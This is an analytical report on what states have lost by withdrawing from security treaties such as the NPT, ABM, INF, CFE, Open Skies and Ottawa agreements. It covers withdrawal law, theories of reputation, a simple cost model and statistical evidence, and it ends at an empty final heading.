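# What states paid for leaving security treaties

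## How states leave treaties and what leaving can cost

A security treaty is an agreement in which states limit their weapons or armed forces, or let one another inspect them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had exploded one before 1967. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the same two countries gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries kept in Europe. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly observation aircraft over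 one another's territory, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines.

At least one state has left each of these six treaties, usually by a route the treaty provided. A state that leaves lawfully can still lose a lot, and how much it loses depends partly on how it leaves.

### Withdrawal clauses and notice

Under treaty law, a state must carry out in good faith any treaty it has joined. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, allows a state to leave either by following the treaty's own provisions or with the consent of all the other parties. Any one party can refuse consent, so the treaty's own provisions matter most. These provisions are usually a withdrawal clause, an article that lets a party leave after giving notice. *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012), cites a study of 142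 randomly chosen agreements, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. More than half of the security agreements in that sample had none, but most of the sampled agreements had only two parties, and all six treaties above have an exit clause.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that no party could leave it, while the UN Secretary-General held that withdrawal would need every other party's consent. North Korea resumed reporting under the covenant in 2000, when it submitted its overdue report.

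Withdrawal clauses most often set a notice period of six or twelve months, according to Helfer. The NPT requires three months, the CFE Treaty 150 days and the other four treaties six months. The departing state must meet all its treaty obligations until the period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for violations it committed while still a party. Helfer regards these rules as a deterrent because a government cannot lawfully break the treaty the day after announcing its exit.

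A state may also revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the notice can serve as a bargaining tool. In May 2020, Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, announced that the United States would leave Open Skies but said it might stay if Russia returned to full compliance (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, 2020). National law can add conditions. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any notice of exit from Open Skies, but the Trump administration gave none, which let it complete the exit before the next presidential term began in January 2021.

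A state that leaves a two-party treaty ends it and frees its rival from the limits at the same time, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty. When one state leaves a treaty with many members, the others normally remain bound, so North Korea's departure from the NPT released none of its neighbours.

### "Extraordinary events" and "supreme interests"

Most treaties let a state leave without giving reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a party leave if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must describe those events in a notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.

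The phrase "extraordinary events" in the NPT's withdrawal clause goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT, give its history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The British and American draft of 1963 listed specific grounds for withdrawal, such as a violation by another party or a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty. The American negotiators thought some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China began to test. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted a general right based on national sovereignty that did not hint at China. "Extraordinary events" was the compromise. Five years later the NPT's drafters added the requirements to state reasons and notify the Security Council.

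Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the drafters added the statement so that the Council and the other parties could judge whether the events were extraordinary enough, and they find North Korea's case inadequate. When North Korea gave notice in March 1993, it cited a US–South Korean military exercise and alleged bias among inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such exercises had been held many times before, the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and a complaint about inspectors has little to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. Helfer notes, however, that these clauses generally leave the decision to the departing state. The text favours that reading, since the party that "decides" is the one leaving. The Council can still act against a threat to peace under the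 UN Charter, but in both 1993 and 2003 disagreement among its permanent members kept it from ordering North Korea to stay.

North Korea also tested the notice period. It halted its 1993 withdrawal one day before the three months ended. On 10 January 2003 it declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the old notice, according to *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the English version from its state news agency, KCNA. By its count, only one day remained. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that a state can resume a notice it halted ten years earlier, though they concede that far more than three months had passed by the time they wrote.

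The ABM Treaty case shows how broadly a state can interpret the "extraordinary events" formula. In its notice of 13 December 2001, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited efforts by other states and by terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and did not accuse Russia of anything.

### Exit, suspension and material breach

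Withdrawal ends a state's membership in a treaty. Under suspension, a state remains a member but stops carrying out its duties, and the Vienna Convention bars the parties from doing anything in the meantime that would obstruct a return to normal operation. A material breach is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or a repudiation of the treaty that the law does not allow. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with many members, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but a single party may suspend its own performance if the breach specially affects it, or if one member's violation radically changes the position of all, as it could in a disarmament treaty.

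The United States used two of these routes on the same day to leave the INF Treaty. In December 2018 Secretary of State Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty over a cruise missile, the 9M729, and gave it 60 days to comply. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) recounts that on 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations immediately, citing customary international law, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's own clause. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day and called for a "symmetrical" response. A mirrored exit is a departure or suspension that a government presents, as Putin did, as an equal reply to another state's.

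Instead of leaving a treaty, a state can stay in and cheat. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, asks why any government would leave publicly when it could break the rules in secret with little chance of detection. One reason is that a state that follows the exit procedure has violated nothing, so the other members cannot impose the treaty's sanctions on it or suspend their own duties in return. A state can also use exit to press for changes to a treaty. The effect of leaving on a state's reputation is less certain, and theories of reputation disagree about it.

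### The departures

| Treaty | What it limited | Who left | Notice | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Spread of nuclear weapons | North Korea | 12 March 1993; halted 11 June 1993; revived 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003, by North Korea's count | US hostility and IAEA bias |
| ABM | Defences against long-range missiles | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Missile threat from terrorists and "rogue states" |
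| INF | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russia's 9M729 missile |
| Open Skies | Secrecy about forces, through observation flights | United States | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights |
| Open Skies | As above | Russia | 18 June 2021 | 18 December 2021 | US exit; no guarantees on flight data or on access to US bases in Europe |
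| CFE | Heavy conventional weapons in Europe | Russia | June 2023, after suspending in December 2007 | 7 November 2023 | NATO's enlargement |
| Ottawa Convention | Anti-personnel landmines | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Military threat from Russia |
| Ottawa Convention | As above | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Military threat from Russia |
| Ottawa Convention | As above | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Military threat from Russia |

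Official withdrawal dates can be misleading because states may stop complying with a treaty before they formally leave it. Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty almost sixteen years before it left, so its partners had already suffered most of their losses by 2007. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted the agency's surveillance equipment between 22 and 24 December 2002. The inspectors left on 31 December, ten days before North Korea announced its withdrawal.

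### Four kinds of cost

Other states can penalise a state that leaves a treaty through sanctions, aid cuts or diplomatic isolation. A state that leaves lawfully is no longer subject to the treaty's own sanctions, so these penalties have to come from outside the treaty. The clearest example is the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in October 2006. They came days after its first nuclear test and more than three years after it left the NPT, so they were probably a response to the test rather than to the exit itself.

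Rivals may respond with counter-armament, building or deploying weapons that the treaty had prevented. After the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, Putin announced that Russia would develop a land-based version of its Kalibr naval cruise missile and hypersonic missiles with ranges the treaty had banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). He added that Russia would deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe or Asia only after the United States had done so there. A threat like this does the leaving state little harm unless the rival carries it out.

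A departing state may also lose the ability to observe the other side. Open Skies members made 1,580 observation flights, 449 of them over Russia, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). The United States gave up its right to take part in these flights in November 2020, and when Russia left a year later, the remaining members could no longer fly over Russia. The ministry put the reduction in the treaty's area at about 80 per cent.

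Lost trust in other dealings is the hardest of these costs to see. In 2018, when President Trump said that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, Japanese officials warned that the move could hinder progress in separate talks on North Korea's denuclearisation. This was only a forecast, and confirming it would require evidence that North Korea refused to make a promise, or to believe an American one, because of the withdrawal.

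The harm from leaving a treaty can fall on the leaving state's allies instead. In February 2019 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left the Europeans "sitting there". Any new Russian missiles would threaten Germany before they threatened Washington. Harm to allies counts as a cost to the leaving state only to the extent that it affects that state in turn, for instance through a weaker alliance or demands for more protection.

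### Compared with what?

The cost of leaving a treaty is the difference between what happened to a state after it left and what would have happened had it stayed (the counterfactual). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival deploys 100 missiles in the five years after a treaty ends, but would have deployed 60 anyway by cheating. Leaving then accounts for 40 missiles, and attributing all 100 to it overstates the cost. The cost can be negative if staying would have been worse.

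How much a state loses by leaving a treaty depends on what would have happened if it had stayed, which nobody can observe. The United States concluded in 2014 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and left in 2019. If Russia would have come back into compliance, leaving looks harmful to the United States. It looks much less harmful if Russia would have kept adding missiles while the United States kept to the limits, and less harmful still if Russia was about to leave as well. Arms control treaties require a departing government to state its reasons, and each one claims that staying would have harmed it more. The government has an interest in making that claim, but it may still be true.

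Timing also complicates the comparison. Allies reacted to the American plan to leave the INF Treaty in October 2018, well before the United States gave notice, and several urged caution. By February 2019, after further consultation, NATO's Secretary General could say that the United States had the full support of all the allies. A study that began on the date of notice would miss the early alarm, and one that ended in October 2018 would make that alarm look like a lasting loss of support.

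Comparing states that left treaties with states that stayed does not isolate the effect of leaving, because the two groups differ in other ways that affect the outcome. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a doctoral dissertation by Bang-Jensen, counted more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The states most prone to leave, even as a share of the treaties they had joined, were often those most invested in cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these countries kept their good standing afterwards, it may have been because of everything else they did. Bang-Jensen also found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, so there are fewer withdrawals of the kind this report covers.

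Those few cases are also not independent of one another. When Russia considered leaving Open Skies in 2021, the United States had already left. The Russian Foreign Ministry said US participation had been a major argument for joining.

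## What reputation theory predicts about lawful withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully has broken no promise, so it loses reputation only if other governments take its departure as a sign of how it will behave later. Scholars disagree about how far governments do this. Most of their theories concern states that violate treaties, so they need some adapting to fit states that give notice and leave.

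### How a state loses reputation

Governments value a reputation for keeping commitments because others will concede more in return for a promise they believe. In Guzman's simple theory (*Reputation and International Law*, 2006), a state that breaks its commitments later gets fewer or worse offers. Other governments estimate how much a state would give up to keep its word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect a reliable state to accept a loss of up to 10 and an unreliable state a loss of up to 4. If a supposedly reliable state breaks a treaty to avoid a loss of 7, it has acted like an unreliable one, and its reputation falls. If the loss would have been 15, other governments would have expected the breach, so its reputation stays the same.

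By this reasoning, a state that leaves a treaty under severe and visible pressure should lose little reputation. Finland shares a long border with Russia and cited the Russian threat as its reason for leaving the landmine ban. Other governments could hardly conclude that Finland would leave its remaining treaties over a small inconvenience. Guzman also accepts that other pressures outweigh the effect of law more often in national security than in trade. He treats reputation as one of several influences, which changes the decision only when the others are close to balanced.

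Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, think most states have several reputations, not the single one assumed in the simplest version of this theory, since a state can be reliable in one field and careless in another. They argue that after a breach, other governments revise their expectations only about agreements that become harder to keep under the same kinds of pressure and that the offending state values no more than the one it broke. They give the example of Haitian security forces who turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission. An American policy maker lamented the blow to his country's credibility, but German officials needed no reassurance about their own protection, because it would never have occurred to them that the United States valued the two commitments equally. If Downs and Jones are right, NATO allies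 should have learned very little about the alliance from the American exit from Open Skies.

Reputational damage confined to one field can still be serious. Guzman points out that if only a state's conduct in trade counts towards its reputation in trade, each trade breach does more harm, because good conduct elsewhere cannot offset it. Downs and Jones themselves expect breaches of security and trade agreements to have wider effects than breaches of environmental or human rights agreements, since a major security shock is also likely to disrupt trade.

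Reputation theorists also distinguish lost reputation from coercion. The states that imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections wanted to change Iraq's behaviour by hurting it, not to protect themselves against Iraqi unreliability in trade. A government that merely distrusts another cuts cooperation where it expects the next breach to hurt it most, whereas a government that wants to coerce cuts cooperation where the target will suffer most. Sanctions after an exit are therefore weak evidence that the departing state has lost its reputation.

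### Governments, partners and rivals

Reputation may also fade when a new government takes office. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, observes that governments decide whether to comply, and that a government with two years left in power has little reason to care about costs that arrive ten years from now. Its successor may be able to repair the damage, depending on what other countries blame. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If foreign governments blamed that administration's own views, a new president could restore American standing fairly easily. If they blamed the range of policies American voters will support, recovery would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom the American system gives any president in foreign affairs, it might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

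The exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties could support any of these judgments. The same administration carried out both, but later presidents have much the same powers. When it left Open Skies, the administration also ignored a notice period that Congress had written into law.

Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, doubts that changes of government matter so much in security. In many of the states that Western governments find most threatening, such as Russia, China and North Korea, the same people have made the decisions for long periods, and foreigners struggle to read a country's politics.

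Blandford's own theory is about rivals. A state that violates a security commitment shows that it will not accept limits it once agreed to, and because the breach is public, other governments can easily agree to treat it as a warning. They may then form alliances against the violator, arm themselves, or refuse it informal help such as troops, bases and votes at the UN. On this account, Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped the United States build its alliances at the start of the Cold War. Such losses normally do a state far more harm than exclusion from future treaties.

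According to Blandford, a state that arms within its obligations causes less alarm because it stays inside limits that others have accepted. This should favour lawful exit, since a government that leaves the INF Treaty and then builds a missile has broken no legal obligation. But its rivals still face the missile, and Blandford acknowledges that weapons are threatening in themselves. Rivals also know that the government wanted to be free to build it.

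In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) argues that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members react and outsiders do not, and finds the same pattern in treaty records since 1945. Treaty exits are public, so both groups should react alike if only information mattered. But members have lost a commitment made to them and suffer from the lost cooperation. They also have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them into the dispute. When the United States left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, Iran's president said that it had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the agreement became hard to continue.

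Schmidt expects the reputational damage to reach other fields when the exit causes direct material losses for the remaining members, as exits from security and economic treaties usually do. The theory covers treaties with many members, and it fits the ABM and INF treaties poorly because each ended when the United States left. An exit can also affect states outside the treaty. Germany was not a party to the INF Treaty, yet Merkel complained that its end left Europeans exposed.

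All these writers assume that the exit itself changes something. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), are more sceptical about what treaties do, and their approach implies that withdrawal only reflects a shift in interests or power that would have reduced cooperation anyway. Schmidt draws from this the testable prediction that cooperation should usually start to fall before the state announces its departure. The decline in American relations with Russia before 2019 fits that account, though it doesn't rule out further harm from the exit. Guzman objects that Goldsmith and Posner leave reputation out of their theory of multilateral treaties even though they concede that governments care about it. His own argument requires only that reputation have some influence on a government's decision, which need not be the main one.

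According to Brewster, theories that explain compliance by reputation can fit very different outcomes. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002, in violation of world trade rules, a believer in reputation could have predicted either wide damage to American credibility or damage confined to trade in a few politically sensitive goods. Predictions about withdrawal are therefore useful only if they specify who will react, in which field and for how long.

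### Whether lawful exit is free

Governments put exit clauses in treaties deliberately, and every member accepts the clause when it joins. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares such a clause to an insurance policy. A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out joins more readily, and accepts stricter limits, if it can leave with little penalty. One can argue from this that lawful exit should carry no penalty, because the other members gained a partner or a stronger treaty from the clause and so have no grounds for complaint when a state uses it.

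That argument assumes that a state can use a right agreed in advance at no cost. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study a related device, the escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend its trade obligations when domestic pressure is unusually strong. In their model, a government that uses the clause bears a cost the parties set beforehand. If there were no cost, governments would use the clause whenever compliance became awkward, and if the cost were too high, they would never use it.

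Under the GATT, the old world trade agreement, a country that used the main escape clause was supposed to compensate its partners or let them withdraw equivalent concessions. Helfer reports that members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation dwindled to a trivial role.

The model covers temporary escape from a treaty's obligations, so it does not apply directly to withdrawal, which is usually meant to last. It does show that governments can agree to a way out and still penalize its use. The exit clauses in security treaties require only notice and, often, a statement of reasons. Their drafters left any further penalty to other governments.

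Those governments may not hold it against a state that it used the clause, but they may still see the exit as a sign that it could leave other treaties. Helfer argues that a government that leaves openly, when it could have cheated, shows some respect for the rules, and that the harm to its reputation "may be minimal". A single exit by a state that rarely leaves treaties resembles a decision never to have joined. Repeated exits, or repeated refusals to join, harm a state's reputation about as much as a record of violations.

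A state's reputation also depends on when and why it leaves. Under the NPT, a state can accept help with peaceful nuclear technology, give three months' notice and then turn its facilities to weapons. Helfer thinks that following the exit procedure does little to protect the reputation of a state that leaves in this way, after its partners have done their part but before it has done its own. An exit in response to an unforeseen change is easier to excuse, particularly if the government explains its reasons.

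The United States tried to do so in March 2005, when it left a protocol that allowed the International Court of Justice to hear disputes about foreign prisoners' access to their consulates. A State Department official said the court had interpreted the underlying convention in an unexpected way. He said the United States would keep to that convention and comply with the judgments already made against it.

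Helfer also describes an experiment, published in 1984, in which players in a cooperation game could leave for a fixed payment. The experimenters expected the cooperative players to leave, since they were earning less than the cheats, but more of the cheats left. The experimenters attributed this to the cooperative players' loyalty to the group. If states behaved in the same way, observers would be right to take departure as a bad sign. But states may behave differently. Bang-Jensen found that the countries that leave treaties most often include some of the most cooperative.

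Schmidt's evidence on the reactions of treaty members also counts against the view that lawful exit does a state no harm. The United States followed the rules when it left the Paris climate agreement, yet the chair of the group representing the least developed countries called its departure a "betrayal". Lawful exit probably harms a state less than breach, since it avoids the treaty's own sanctions and some of the alarm that Blandford describes, but the other members' prior consent does not remove the harm entirely.

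### A simple model of the decision

Some of the game models that Helfer reviews let players leave at no cost, and others pay them a fixed sum for leaving. In international affairs the value of leaving depends on sanctions, lost cooperation and the reactions of rivals, which can be set out in one sum. Let g be what a state gains each year from being free of the treaty. Against this it must set three costs:

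- S, a penalty it pays once, at the time of exit;
- qV, the cooperation it loses each year, where V is the yearly value of its other cooperation and q is the share lost;
- A, the yearly cost of rivals' reactions, chiefly the weapons they build.

Each term counts only the difference that leaving makes. The sum needs two more quantities. The discount factor, d, expresses how much a government cares about the future: with d at 0.9, a cost of 10 next year weighs as much as a cost of 9 today. The number of years before the recurring costs begin is k. A steady gain of g a year is then worth g/(1−d) today, and the recurring costs are worth dᵏ(qV + A)/(1−d). Exit pays when the gain exceeds all the costs, and multiplying through by (1−d) gives the condition in yearly terms:

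**g > (1−d)S + dᵏ(qV + A)**

With the invented values d = 0.9, S = 10, V = 100, q = 0.05 and A = 3, the penalty contributes 1, the lost cooperation 5 and the rivals' reactions 3. If the lost cooperation and the rivals' reactions start at once, a state gains by leaving only if freedom from the treaty is worth more than 9 a year. If both take three years to begin, their combined contribution falls from 8 to about 5.8, and the threshold falls to about 6.8. Such a delay is realistic because rivals need time to design and build missiles, and it makes leaving more attractive.

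The theories of reputation differ mainly over the lost cooperation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of cooperation are with fellow members of the treaty, and that 30 are in security. With the other numbers unchanged and no delay, the threshold depends heavily on who reacts:

| Who reacts to the exit | Lost cooperation, as a steady yearly cost | Exit pays if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All states, in every field, permanently | 5 | 9 |
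| Fellow members only | 3 | 7 |
| All states, until a new government takes over after four years | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| All states, in security only | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Nobody, because cooperation would have fallen anyway | 0 | 4 |

Even in the last row, a state that leaves still faces the penalty and the rivals' weapons. Blandford's theory is relevant to A. If an unlawful departure doubled the rivals' reaction, the threshold in the first row would rise from 9 to 12.

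S may be close to zero for a strong state. Whaling nations have left the international whaling convention, or threatened to, more than a dozen times. American law authorises sanctions against states that flout the whaling rules, including states that have left, but studies that Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed them for this reason. It had more important interests at stake with countries such as Japan and Russia.

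A weak state has less protection of this kind. Downs and Jones also expect small and developing states to suffer quite large reputational penalties for their own breaches. Suppose a state dependent on aid and a few trading partners faces a one-off penalty of 100 instead of 10. Its threshold rises from 9 to 18 if the recurring costs start at once, and from 6.8 to 15.8 if they start after three years. The penalty now makes up more than half of the total, so delay lowers the threshold by a much smaller proportion.

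Suppose d falls to 0.5, as it might for leaders who expect to lose power soon, and the delay is still three years. With a penalty of 10, the threshold drops to 6, because distant losses hardly count. With a penalty of 100, it rises to 51, because the government bears the penalty at once while the gains come slowly. Brewster's point about short terms in office therefore implies that a damaged reputation deters withdrawal less and immediate sanctions deter it more.

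The model also suggests that the historical record is biased. States that expected heavy penalties will mostly have stayed in their treaties, so nobody can observe the penalties they would have faced for leaving. A weak state that left anyway either expected to gain a great deal, as a government seeking nuclear weapons might, or underestimated the penalty.

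## Statistical studies of treaty withdrawals since 1945

Theories of reputation differ on whether all governments, only the remaining members or nobody will react when a state leaves a treaty. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tests all three predictions on the same records by counting how many agreements other states made with the leaving state before and after its exit.

### Schmidt's data

The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them in the United Nations Treaty Series. Schmidt used this register to collect 2,579 multilateral treaties (those with three or more members) and the ratifications and withdrawals that states recorded between 1945 and 2010. States joined these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew from them 1,430 times.

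Many of the withdrawals harmed nobody. The members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, and countries left the GATT because they were joining its successor, the World Trade Organization. Schmidt excluded these cases and kept 572 unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a treaty while the others remain bound by it. The main analysis uses only the 222 that were the first from their treaty, because one exit can prompt others, and members may change their behaviour just because they expect more departures. If several states left a treaty in the same year, Schmidt counted all of them as first. By that rule, all five states that gave notice under the Ottawa Convention in 2025 would count as first.

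Schmidt measures a state's cooperation with the leaving state by counting the treaties it joins each year that the leaving state already belongs to. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so its score for cooperation with the United States that year is four.

### How the comparison works

This number might fall after an exit only because states were joining fewer treaties anyway. Schmidt therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Here the affected group is the states that belonged to the abandoned treaty, and the comparison group is states outside it that shared some other treaty with the leaving state.

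The paper illustrates the method with seven imaginary states, A to G, and three treaties. State C belongs to all three and leaves Treaty 1, whose other members are A and B.

| Group | Treaties joined with C before its exit | Average per state | Treaties joined with C after its exit | Average per state | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Treaty 1 (A, B) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
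| Non-members (D, E, F, G) | 4 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average number of treaties that members joined with C fell by 1, but the average for non-members fell by 0.5 over the same period, so Schmidt attributes only the remaining 0.5 to the exit. This amounts to one fewer treaty with C for every two members.

This reasoning holds only if both groups would have followed parallel trends had C stayed. To make that more plausible, Schmidt matched each real treaty member with up to five non-members that, in the four years before the exit, had joined treaties with the leaving state at a similar rate, traded with it about as much, and had similar levels of power and democracy.

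Schmidt also reran the analysis with a false exit date two years before the real one. Contrary to the prediction drawn from Goldsmith and Posner, cooperation did not fall significantly before the exit. The matching cannot account for everything, however, and Schmidt acknowledges that a treaty may matter more to some members than to others, which could affect how they react.

### What the leaving states lost

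Over the seven years starting with the exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaving state, relative to matched non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 per cent in the fourth year. Ten years after the exit, members were still joining treaties with that state at a lower rate than before.

The loss is modest in absolute terms. The average treaty had about 25 members, and each joined on average 2.1 treaties with the leaving state in the year before it left. At that pace, they would have deposited 368 ratifications over seven years. Schmidt's estimate implies 339, which is 29 fewer, or slightly more than one treaty per member.

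Non-members did not measurably change their behaviour. The states that left joined fewer treaties afterwards, but the drop was no larger with their former partners than with other states, so it cannot explain the gap.

The effect was larger when the exit was more prominent, as when the leaving state was a major power, the treaty had at least 20 members, or the treaty was the charter of an international organisation. It was also larger for treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, who takes charge only of major agreements open to all states. Schmidt found no statistically significant effect among treaties with fewer than 19 members. Major powers may escape sanctions, but they evidently still suffer this loss. In the raw averages for major-power exits, non-members also joined slightly fewer treaties afterwards, so the finding that non-members do not react is least secure for states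 such as the United States and Russia.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Schmidt also ran a more conventional regression on the same exits, which gave an estimated fall of between 2 and 3.4 per cent. Schmidt prefers the matched comparison because the conventional method is biased when exits recur and happen at different times.

The results also vary by period. In the matched comparison, the effect was weaker between 1962 and 1991 and strongest after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the conventional regression, Schmidt could not distinguish it from zero before 1980. Schmidt suggests that relations among the great powers may explain the difference. If rivalry among them weakens the effect, exits in the 2020s may have a smaller effect than the average.

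In the earlier numerical example, fellow members accounted for 60 of a state's 100 units of cooperation, and the state lost 5 per cent of those 60, or 3 units a year. A loss of 7.9 per cent would be about 4.7 units and would raise the gain needed to justify leaving from 7 to about 8.7. This conversion is rough, because a count of ratifications gives a minor technical convention the same weight as a disarmament treaty, and because joining a treaty that already has 150 members is weak evidence of how a state regards any one of them.

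### How far the results apply to security treaties

Schmidt tested whether the damage spreads to other fields by comparing 129 exits from economic or security treaties with 112 from environmental or human rights treaties. Some treaties belonged to both groups. After either kind of exit, the other members joined fewer treaties with the leaving state in the same group of fields. After economic or security exits, they also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it.

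Exits from environmental and human rights treaties had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and part of the fall in that cooperation began before the exits. When Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups of fields, which cut the number of exits from 129 to 77, exits in one group had a weaker effect on cooperation in the other.

Of the 129 economic and security exits, 121 were from economic treaties and nine from security treaties (one treaty counted as both). The evidence that the damage spreads therefore comes almost entirely from economic treaties. A government that loses export markets when a partner leaves a trade agreement has a direct reason to retaliate elsewhere. Nine cases are too few to establish whether governments react the same way when a partner leaves an arms treaty.

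Most of the departures that matter for arms control are also missing. Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties, such as the ABM and INF treaties, because the register usually does not show which side ended them, and either side could be responsible if cooperation later declines. The data end in 2010 because states are often slow to register treaties, so the later exits from the CFE, Open Skies and Ottawa treaties are not included. Of the four multilateral treaties discussed here, only the NPT lost a member in the period covered.

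Only two of the 222 departures in the register broke the treaty's notice rules. In 2003 Britain gave four days' notice, instead of three months, before leaving an agreement on visa-free travel for refugees, and China gave no notice when it left the International Rice Commission. In practice, the 7.9 per cent is an estimate of what states lose when they follow the rules. Schmidt thinks it is probably too low, because the register omits states that simply stopped complying and includes many exits of no political importance.

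### France and NATO in 1966

Because security exits were scarce, Schmidt examined one in detail. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's joint military arrangements, though it remained in the alliance. Schmidt treats this as a unilateral exit from the 14-member treaty on the status of allied forces stationed in one another's countries.

The allies lost their legal basis for keeping officers in France, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, estimated the cost of moving out at $175 million to $275 million.

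France's exit was expected. De Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and the allies began preparing in the summer of 1965. If they had changed their behaviour in anticipation, they should have joined fewer treaties with France before 1966. But NATO members and other states followed similar trends in joining treaties with France over the five years before the exit, and NATO members fell behind over the next three.

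President Lyndon Johnson had ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but they still looked for ways to punish France. In April, senior officials decided to press West Germany to demand terms France would not accept for keeping French troops in the country. George Ball, the under secretary of state, said de Gaulle had "repudiated a solemn agreement". Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, likened de Gaulle's conduct to Hitler's during the Munich crisis.

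Governments outside NATO reacted quite differently. Schmidt searched *The Japan Times* for March and April 1966 and found 46 articles that mentioned both France and NATO, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. The Soviet Union evidently saw the exit as an opportunity, and its ambassador in Paris said it would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

Some of the harm to France came through other negotiations. Britain used France's estrangement from its partners in the European Economic Community to revive its own bid to join. The United States used France's isolation there to push through the Kennedy Round of world trade talks. Schmidt believes these initiatives succeeded partly because isolation led France to go along with them.

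The damage ended sooner than in the average case. NATO members began joining more treaties with France around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970, and by 1972 they were back at the earlier rate. Many allied officials had assumed that they could wait for him to go. Schmidt's data also leave out what a state does around the time it leaves, and the French case cannot separate the effect of that conduct from the effect of the exit. France expelled allied troops and a headquarters, and its allies would probably have resented that whatever the legal form.

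France's exit gave its allies openings to agree on new rules, but Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that withdrawals were followed by fewer reforms overall. The remaining members adopted more reforms to the treaty that the state had left and fewer to similar treaties with comparable memberships.

Schmidt argues that the remaining members reform the abandoned treaty to keep cooperation going, while damaged relations with the withdrawing state hold up negotiations elsewhere. The withdrawing state has no say in reforms to the treaty it left, and it is harmed along with everyone else when reforms elsewhere don't happen.

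### Leaving international organisations

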